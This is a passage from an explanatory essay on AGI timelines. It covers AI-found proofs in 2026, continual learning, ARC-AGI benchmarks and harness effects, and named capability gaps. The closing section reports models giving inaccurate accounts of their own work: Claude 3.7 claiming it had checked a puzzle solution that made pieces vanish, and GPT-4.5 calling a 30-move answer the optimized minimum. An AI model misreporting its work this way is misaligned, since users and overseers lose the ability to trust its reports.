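| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Independent specialists have certified it |
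| Navier–Stokes without an external force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November) | Nobody outside the team has checked it, and a numerical part is still unreleased |

Mathematicians trust these proofs largely because of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

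Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but dozens of people had compiled it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof and that two tools confirmed it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* notes that the Clay prize will take longer, because its rules require publication in a suitable journal and at least two years of scrutiny.

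On a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or about 3%. The famous results came from newer models, much larger efforts, or months of work with an expert. OpenAI's successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The total was at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person.

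### Who had the ideas

OpenAI's staff also helped direct the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. They used a coding agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups.

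The agents' proof was new, but it is hard to say how many of the ideas behind it they copied. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and mathematicians had been closing in on the problem for years. Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on a closely related problem. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models.

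Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Some of those steps are beyond his expertise, and he warns that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

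Alpöge gives one specific example of Claude's contribution. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested how long the proof's chain of theta lifts should be. Theta lifts are a known method for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The length is an important choice within that method, but it isn't a new concept in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Other parts of the proof may contain one.

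### What each side would have predicted

Demski expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a clever doctoral student interesting. He also believed training could take models beyond human level on problems where a program can check the answer. A correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 went further than he predicted and came sooner.

Benson-Tilsen predicted that, within the next few years, language models working on their own probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or do insightful science. He did not predict that AI would fail to solve famous problems. He thought that no AI achievement could be interesting, superhuman and general all at once. A proof that nobody else could find would be interesting and superhuman, but he could still say that the system that found it lacks general understanding.

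His predictions have therefore held up so far, but his theory has lost some support. If models mostly gain what is already in their data, as he wrote, a proof like this should be surprising. On Demski's view, one was bound to come eventually. Suppose the results are three times as likely if current methods contain the essentials of intelligence as if they don't. Then someone who gave current methods a 10% chance of containing those essentials should move to 25%, and someone at 50% should move to 75%. The factor of three is a guess, and it would be smaller for anyone who thinks mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic search.

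Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof in Lean is either valid or invalid, so agents can try millions of steps and keep the ones that work. Few other kinds of work offer such quick and reliable feedback.

### Whether a solved problem requires a new concept

Posing a problem is part of the creative work of solving it. Riemann had to notice that the zeros of a particular function govern the distribution of the primes before anyone could try to prove where those zeros lie. An AI that proves his hypothesis has not shown that it could have asked the question. This limits what the evidence from 2026 can show, because AGI would also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

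But people often invent concepts to solve problems that others have posed. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof needs new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof contains one of these, and Claude may have contributed to it. If he was wrong, this is a clear example of the missing update, because the problem needed less originality than the experts had believed. The proof is so long and rough that no one can tell yet whether he was right.

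The Navier–Stokes proof has taught mathematicians little so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks its 166 pages could help the field after serious rewriting. This fits Benson-Tilsen's prediction about insightful science. But a proof may be hard to read because it explains a good idea badly, not because its author lacked insight.

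AGI timelines also depend on whether the missing ideas about intelligence resemble these problems. If tests can quickly show that a new way of learning is better, AI might find it by the same kind of large-scale search that found the proofs, although a training run costs far more than checking a proof in Lean. Benson-Tilsen thinks that tests with short tasks and clear scores miss most of what matters.

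Mathematicians may soon have a more direct comparison. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Other mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, they can track which new concepts from each proof other mathematicians start to use. Benson-Tilsen should expect nearly all of those concepts to come from Masullo's proof.

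## Test the claim that learning on the job and messy work will hold AI back

A sceptic can accept that AI will be superhuman at mathematics and coding and still expect it to fail at most jobs. 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest case against AGI by 2030. On this view, AI will stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context, because companies can't train it on them as they train it on proofs. The sceptic adds that most office jobs consist largely of such tasks. In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave medicine as an example. AI can already diagnose accurately, but a doctor also guides a patient through six months of treatment and adjusts it as the patient's needs change. If the sceptic is right, AI revenue will level off once AI has automated the checkable work, investment will shrink, and AGI could slip to the late 2030s or beyond.

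### Few attempts and late results

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs many scored attempts. A company can give a thousand copies of a coding agent the same program with a missing feature, run tests on each result and reinforce whatever worked. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel calls such tasks "grindable", because the company can restart them from an identical state as often as it likes. He thinks being able to repeat a task this way matters as much as having a clear answer. A company can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Companies therefore have to build their own copies of popular websites and programs, which takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slow to learn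 to use a computer as people do.

No company can build a copy of an election, a court case or a new business, so a model has to practise on real ones. Suppose a model needs 10,000 scored attempts to learn a skill, and the company can run 1,000 at once. Training takes 50 minutes if each attempt takes five minutes, 20 hours if each takes two hours, and five years if each takes six months. In the last case, the company also needs 1,000 real projects at a time.

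Each result is also less useful. When a task takes six months and several thousand decisions, a single success or failure gives little indication of which decisions caused it. A model that nearly always fails also learns little from each attempt, because a pass-or-fail result carries only 0.08 bits of information on average when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, compared with one bit when both outcomes are equally likely.

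80,000 Hours replies that a second AI model can grade work that no program can check, since judging a strategy is easier than devising one. This is slower and uses more compute, but it provides a training signal. Writing is an encouraging case. In March 2026, The New York Times found that most people preferred AI's writing to famous authors' work, including Cormac McCarthy's and Ursula K. Le Guin's. But a reader can judge a page in minutes, while someone grading a business plan has to predict what would happen if a company followed it. If the grader predicts badly, training will produce plans that score well but fail in practice.

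The other reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are harder to check, as they seem to have done when o1 improved at legal reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees plenty of this carryover. He gives a 90% chance that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, though one of his remaining concerns is the need for verification. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but expects models to do worse on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. He adds that people can check parts of many jobs that they can't check as a whole.

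Amodei also said that a model may get worse when it handles longer texts than it saw in training. Patel asks why training on short tasks should carry over to building a company if it doesn't fully carry over to long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. METR's findings are more direct evidence, and they are mixed. Models have improved as quickly on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, but they have not designed a useful evaluation.

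### An employee after six months

Patel's better-known objection is about learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and writing essays with him. These short, language-only tasks should suit the models well, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. The models did not improve this way. A model would start to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended.

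He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No student will play well on a first attempt, however good the instructions become.

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains why language models lack it. A company freezes a model's parameters on release, so a chatbot that seems to remember a user is only looking up stored notes. Simply training the model further on new material overwrites much of what the parameters held before. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago. The human brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories in the hippocampus while another region changes slowly. Freezing the parameters also stops malicious users from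 teaching a model to be racist.

A company could instead collect training data for each task in advance. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that this would be enough to automate white-collar work within five years even if AI made no other progress. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he tells of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argues that nobody would build a separate training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the laboratory's next small task. People do a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks change daily.

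He also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying experts to help teach models to use Excel or a web browser. He argues that this is a waste if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But the companies can sell those skills now, and teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Their spending suggests that they don't expect human-like learning in the next year or so, but it is much weaker evidence of what they expect by 2036.

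### Long memories, stored notes and new designs

A model may not need to change its parameters to learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that long context, good summaries and detailed documentation could have much the same effect. Context is the text a model can take into account at one time. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a new employee takes in roughly two million words, or 2.7 million tokens, in six months of full-time work (about 1,000 hours). In January 2026, the longest context windows held one to two million tokens, so all the words from those six months would nearly fit, although what the employee saw and practised would not.

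Even when all the text fits in the context, models tend to use it less well as the context gets longer. Summaries take up less space but leave things out. In mid-2025, Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Better summaries would fix some of these failures, but they wouldn't help much with skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone.

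Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Patel exaggerates the difference between people and models. In a reply to the June essay, he argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting what they do, which reinforcement learning could imitate. AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each example, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt expects that some extra training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but no company offers this as an easy-to-use feature.

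He also points out that the agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had only three hours. Nobody learns much about an employer in three hours, so those agents must have been failing for other reasons. This was a good answer in 2025, but it gets weaker as agents take on work that lasts weeks, where people benefit from what they learn along the way.

Companies can already adapt a model cheaply with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. The new parameters take up about as much storage as a short phone video. This method works for small changes but not for teaching a model a substantially new skill.

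Google's researchers have tried more ambitious designs. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own parameters during use when something surprising happens. In Nested Learning, from November 2025, some layers change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to preserve the old. Google's test model for Nested Learning, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. The tests measured how well HOPE retained information and did not show that it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The paper's lead author also doubted that the method would be enough.

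Forecasts for when AI will learn as people do vary widely. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to this problem in 2026. With a month of 2026 left, Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities. In December 2025, he expected an early version within a year and human-level learning five to ten years after that. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of it happening by the end of 2028, because he expects automated research to speed up progress. He imagines a crude method at first, with a company retraining its model weekly, and later daily, on data that includes real work.

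AI that learns on the job could have large effects whenever it arrives, because copies of a model could pool what they learned, giving one system experience from thousands of jobs at once. Patel doubts this would give one company a runaway lead, because the first versions will work badly and competitors will copy them.

### Years of failure, then months of success

A long task can look hopeless for years while AI improves steadily. Suppose an agent must get every step right and has the same chance of success, *p*, at each one. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* rises from 90% to 99%, the agent's chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. Finding and booking a suitable hotel takes tens of steps, so this improvement turns a nearly useless agent into a useful one.

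The table shows what happens as the error rate repeatedly halves, for a 20-step task and for a project of 500 steps.

| Chance of an error at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Practically 0% |
| 5% | 36% | Practically 0% |
| 2.5% | 60% | Practically 0% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 4% |
| 0.31% | 94% | 21% |
| 0.16% | 97% | 46% |
| 0.08% | 98% | 68% |

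If the error rate halved every year, the agent would almost always fail the 500-step project for the first four years. Over the next three years, its success rate would rise from 4% to 68%. Failure at long projects today is therefore weak evidence that agents will still fail at them in five years. Success at short tasks is also weak evidence that agents will soon complete long projects, since an agent that completes 78% of 20-step tasks would complete only 0.2% of 500-step projects.

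Coding agents seem to have made a jump of this kind. In an interview Patel published in October 2025 under the title *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said agents were "slop" and would take ten years to get right. 80,000 Hours recounts that two months later, after trying new agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer". Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, said in January 2026 that AI's analysis began well and then turned to garbage. By May, he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months.

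Neither man published measurements, and both were describing particular kinds of work. Karpathy's surprise was about programming tools, so it isn't a new forecast of when AGI will arrive. He has also said the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from solving continual learning.

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but an agent can correct its errors. If it makes a mistake at one step in ten and fixes 90% of its mistakes, it ends up with 99% of steps right. Coding agents can find many errors by running the code. In messy work there is often nothing to run, so Greenblatt's point about judging one's own work is especially important.

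The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose an agent gets each of 19 steps right 99% of the time, but the twentieth depends on knowing how a particular firm works, and the agent gets that one right only 30% of the time. It would complete 25% of tasks. If it made a tenth as many errors on the other 19 steps, it would still complete only 29%. People with short timelines expect the weakest step to improve along with the rest, but Patel argues that it won't without continual learning.

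### Ruthenis's predictions after twenty months

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that none of the known ways to improve AI would lead to AGI. He also listed what he expected to see instead, which makes the sceptical case unusually easy to check.

| Prediction | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though it may take years | Nine months late: AI mastered the hardest tier in September 2026 |
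| Much longer reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | Looks wrong: AI has settled hundreds of open problems |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong for the computer-checked proofs, though people chose the problems and directed some of the work |
| GPT-5 will be a smaller advance than GPT-4.5 was, and the pattern will continue through GPT-6 | Wrong for mathematics and coding, though he was mainly predicting the gains from larger pretraining runs |
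| Reinforcement learning won't carry over much to work that is hard to check | Undecided |
| In the 2030s, language models will be useful tools, and present methods won't have produced AGI | Not yet due |

Ruthenis's predictions have held up better on timing than on what AI can do. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and that it might invalidate his other predictions. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough to make his remaining predictions less credible. He also thought models were good only at problems whose solutions were in their training data, or very similar ones, which is hard to reconcile with AI finding proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

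He also argued that models can't stay focused through a long task, and cited agents that got stuck in loops while playing games. When 80,000 Hours first published its essay in March 2025, Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours, around human level, using only what appears on the screen. This counts against Ruthenis, but it is weaker evidence against Patel, because a company can restart a video game as often as it likes.

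Even if Ruthenis is right about present methods, AGI may not be far off. He guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, which puts them between 2030 and 2040. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt AGI in 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt it by 2036.

### A missing ability or slow adoption

Firms may get little from AI because it can't do the work, or because they are slow to change how they operate. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy but not AGI itself, which depends only on what a system can do.

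Patel thinks slow adoption is mostly an excuse. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy at once, so AGI should be able to do the same. It might even have an easier time, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy a model that had already done the job well instead of risking a new hire. But an immigrant can hold a professional licence and take legal responsibility for mistakes. Laws and customers' preference for dealing with people would slow AI down in some jobs however capable it was.

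He also argues from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. That was an exaggeration, since by 80,000 Hours' growth figures, white-collar wages of $25 trillion were then about 1,000 times the companies' revenue. Their revenue is still tiny compared with the wages AGI could replace, but in less than a year the ratio has fallen to about 250.

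People who want to use AI and have little to stop them provide better evidence. Patel runs a small business and doesn't need anyone's permission to automate a transcript. He spent a hundred hours trying, but still hired a person. OpenAI has strong reasons to use its own agents, but they fail more than half of its research tasks that take two to eight hours. In both cases, the AI's ability is the main limit.

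When agents became good at coding, people adopted them quickly. In the summer of 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion about 2040 said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles had not appeared. Adoption may be slower in medicine or law, but slow adoption doesn't explain why AI can't yet do most office jobs.

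Tests of realistic work don't settle how soon AI will learn on the job. 80,000 Hours reports rapid progress on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge-work tasks. High scores on separate tasks would show that a model can do much of what an employee does in a day, but not that it would improve over six months in the job.

### If AI research is the exception

Patel still holds most of his objection but no longer draws the same conclusion from it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and couldn't be his video editor.

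In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. The mathematical results of 2026 changed his mind, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions of its own. He now thinks AI research suits present models unusually well. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a good new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and they can measure whether it does. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

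One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He also cited his study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs do. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating more of it, which they can do without experts in other fields. This supports Patel's view of pretraining. But in his monologue on data, he says that each skill taught after pretraining takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes.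 AI can't yet automate this work for skills it doesn't already have.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also shortened his timelines, though he remains much more doubtful about automated research. He used to rely on a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Perception, movement and common sense evolved over a far longer period than mathematical ability, so he expected AI to take longer to acquire them. In a discussion that Epoch AI published, he agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as his colleague Matthew Barnett's. In an interview about two years after ChatGPT appeared, he told Patel that AI would need about 30 years to do everything a remote worker can do.

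By November 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10–20% chance that AI would start to rapidly accelerate its own progress within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. A constant 5% chance each year fits both of Erdil's figures, since it gives a 14% chance within three years and a median of 2040. At that rate, the chance within ten years is about 40%, half of what a confident short timeline requires.

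Suppose someone accepts a 20% chance that automated research will produce AGI within ten years. To reach 80% overall, they have to believe that ordinary research has a 75% chance of solving continual learning and messy work by late 2036 if the acceleration doesn't happen. In December 2025, Patel estimated that human-level learning would arrive between about 2031 and 2036, which would leave just enough time. But he also expected that, once models could learn better, people would discover other abilities the models lacked.

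Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop. A company can let a model practise an existing game millions of times, so the date AI achieves this won't by itself show much about learning on the job. A more revealing test would be to give a model a game released after its training and compare how many hours it and a person need to beat it.

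## Weigh the pattern of gaps named and then closed

Critics have named many abilities that they said AI lacks, most recently learning on the job. Later models have gained many of the abilities named earlier, and people with short timelines expect the rest to follow. Mateusz, who attended a live discussion between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, drew the opposite conclusion.

Mateusz borrowed an argument from debates about AI safety. A pessimist names a way AI could go wrong, an optimist suggests a fix, the pessimist names another danger, and so on. Eventually the pessimist points out that there will also be dangers nobody has thought of, so fixing them one at a time won't be enough, because the first one missed is fatal. He applied this reasoning to AI's abilities. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming of language models and Demski can suggest a way around it, but after enough rounds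 Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. To be confident of superintelligence soon, Demski would need a general account of intelligence that covers them in advance.

Suppose AGI requires AI companies to close several gaps, each with an independent 90% chance of closing within ten years. The chance that all of them close in that time is 81% with two gaps, 59% with five and 35% with ten. A forecaster could therefore be right about the odds for each gap and still be wrong to be 80% confident of AGI within ten years.

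Demski made two replies. The first is that safety and capability research differ in what happens after a failure. An unsolved safety problem in a superintelligent system could kill everyone, but a researcher whose new training method fails can try another the next day. Capability research is whack-a-mole "with infinite retries", so it doesn't need a general theory. The second reply, which he took from *AI 2027*, is that people don't have to hit every mole themselves, because an AI good enough at AI research can "take the mallet".

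Mateusz answered in a later comment that endless retries guarantee success only if there is endless time, while the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030. He suspected that the gaps have a common cause, and he asked whether many separate fixes would ever add up to solving it. They might, if together they also covered problems nobody had foreseen. Otherwise the cause would go on producing new failures for longer than anyone could keep fixing them. One reply was that researchers who fix individual gaps can find the cause by noticing what the gaps have in common. Another commenter thought the cause was already known, and that the lack of continual learning was a large part of it.

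If the gaps share a cause, AGI could be nearer or further away than the arithmetic above implies, because that arithmetic assumes gaps close independently. If one advance can remove the cause of all ten, closing them all would be little harder than closing one. But if nobody finds that advance, closing the first nine may have brought AGI no closer. Some past fixes for named gaps removed a shared cause, and others did not.

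### From a pushed table to unsolved mathematics

In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Yann LeCun predicted that language models would never learn that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" would not know it. According to 80,000 Hours, within a few months GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency, and GPT-4 could answer them easily.

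LeCun was wrong about what models can learn from text, but his question soon became a poor test. He had explained the answer on a popular podcast, so later models could have trained on text containing his explanation. A fairer test would have used many new questions of the same kind.

Other gaps from that interview are still open. LeCun asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving system can't despite millions of hours of simulated practice. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him repeating the question in a later interview and adding that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. He also got the order of progress wrong. In 2022, he ranked basic physics first among the problems AI had to solve and put whatever sets people apart from other animals at "number 634", but AI has since reached research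 mathematics and still can't reliably clear a table.

| Gap | When critics or testers posed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An object on a pushed table | 2022 | GPT-4 answered easily in 2023 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) | 2019 | Contest winners scored about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024; OpenAI's o3 broke through in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | March 2025 | The contest winner scored 24% in 2025; large commercial models have since made rapid progress |
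| FrontierMath | 2024 | OpenAI claimed 25% for o3 in December 2024 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest problems) | 2025 | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | March 2026 | The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% or 99.9% in September |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 unsolved problems) | 2026 | Epoch AI listed six as solved by AI in September 2026 |
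| Driving after 20 hours' practice, clearing a table | 2022 and later | Open |
| Learning on the job | 2025 | Open |

The 98% comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. Epoch AI built Tier 4 to be too hard for AI models, and it stayed that way for just over a year.

A table like this exaggerates how reliably gaps close. People remember a "never" that proved wrong and forget the critics whose examples still hold. Benchmark designers also choose problems that current models fail but that look solvable, and companies work hard on the famous ones. Nobody has compiled a complete list of the gaps critics named in, say, 2019 and counted how many remain.

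### How a benchmark wears out

The ARC series was an attempt to build a test that training couldn't spoil. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how language models did poorly on the puzzles for five years, even as the models grew larger. Even the models of early 2026 do poorly if they answer without first reasoning step by step. Scores jumped when OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason, and the same change closed gaps in mathematics, science and coding, which makes it the best example so far of one fix closing many gaps.

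ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder, so that people need about five minutes for each. AI companies' scores rose here too, but ARC Prize believes part of the rise came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

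ARC Prize had kept the official test puzzles private, but that was no longer enough to make them unfamiliar to models. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, then train the next model on the solutions that a program confirms. The hidden puzzles are then new to that model only in the way that a fresh multiplication problem is new to someone who has practised multiplication.

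### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

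This comes close to testing whether a model can learn a game released after its training about as fast as a person can. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cut-off, but that game is a sequel to a well-known one. ARC Prize designed its games to resemble neither existing games nor one another, and designed the 110 private games to differ from the 25 public ones.

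A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a small allowance for beating the person. Taking twice as many actions therefore scores 25%. The test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level scores at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, but completing only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would still earn 6.7% overall. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, so even it was failing almost everything rather than just playing slowly.

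ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished it. This shows that each game is solvable by humans, but not that most people would finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

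### One model, two scores

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same 55 private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, it keeps the model's reply but discards the private reasoning behind it. When the history gets too long, it deletes the oldest part. A model can still play well if it writes good notes in its replies, but otherwise it has to work out the game again at every move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers to any developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarizes a long history instead of cutting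 off the beginning.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. With both features on, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Astra's runs with the Provider Adapter were also faster and cheaper. It isn't clear which feature helps more. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% without it. That setting should have left little reasoning to preserve, so the summaries may account for much of the gain.

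The standard harness gives the right comparison for measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different tests. On the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the 99.9% is the better guide to what AI can now do, because human players remember their earlier thinking and a company that uses an AI agent has no reason to make it forget.

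ARC Prize disagrees in part, since it thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. It worries more about harnesses that contain human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. This is the sort of fix Mateusz had in mind, because it removes one failure without fixing the cause. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games, and Astra solved practically all of them with it.

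Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that they didn't. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

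The result is weaker evidence of how well AI handles ordinary work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The Next Web reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as its predecessor. Astra did better on long office tasks but worse on another set of economically valuable tasks. If the gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a new general ability to learn, it should show up more widely, although the first tests after a release may miss it.

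### When a fixed failure is no evidence

In April 2025, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, took an unusually firm position on such successes. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* lists simple things that the models of the time got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares, which takes 15 moves to solve. Claude 3.7 made pieces vanish and reappear but said it had checked its work, and GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution that it called the carefully optimized minimum. Models also asked several questions at once after he had told them to ask one. In stories he wrote with Claude, a character touched something in the pocket of a jacket she had earlier left in a closet, and two federal agents posed as health inspectors to enter a hospital where they already had legal authority.

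Sotala listed tasks that models had failed and argued that models able to do so many harder things should have managed them. The failures suggested to him that the models apply familiar patterns without looking at the actual problem. He then wrote that future models' success at everything on his list would give "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI.

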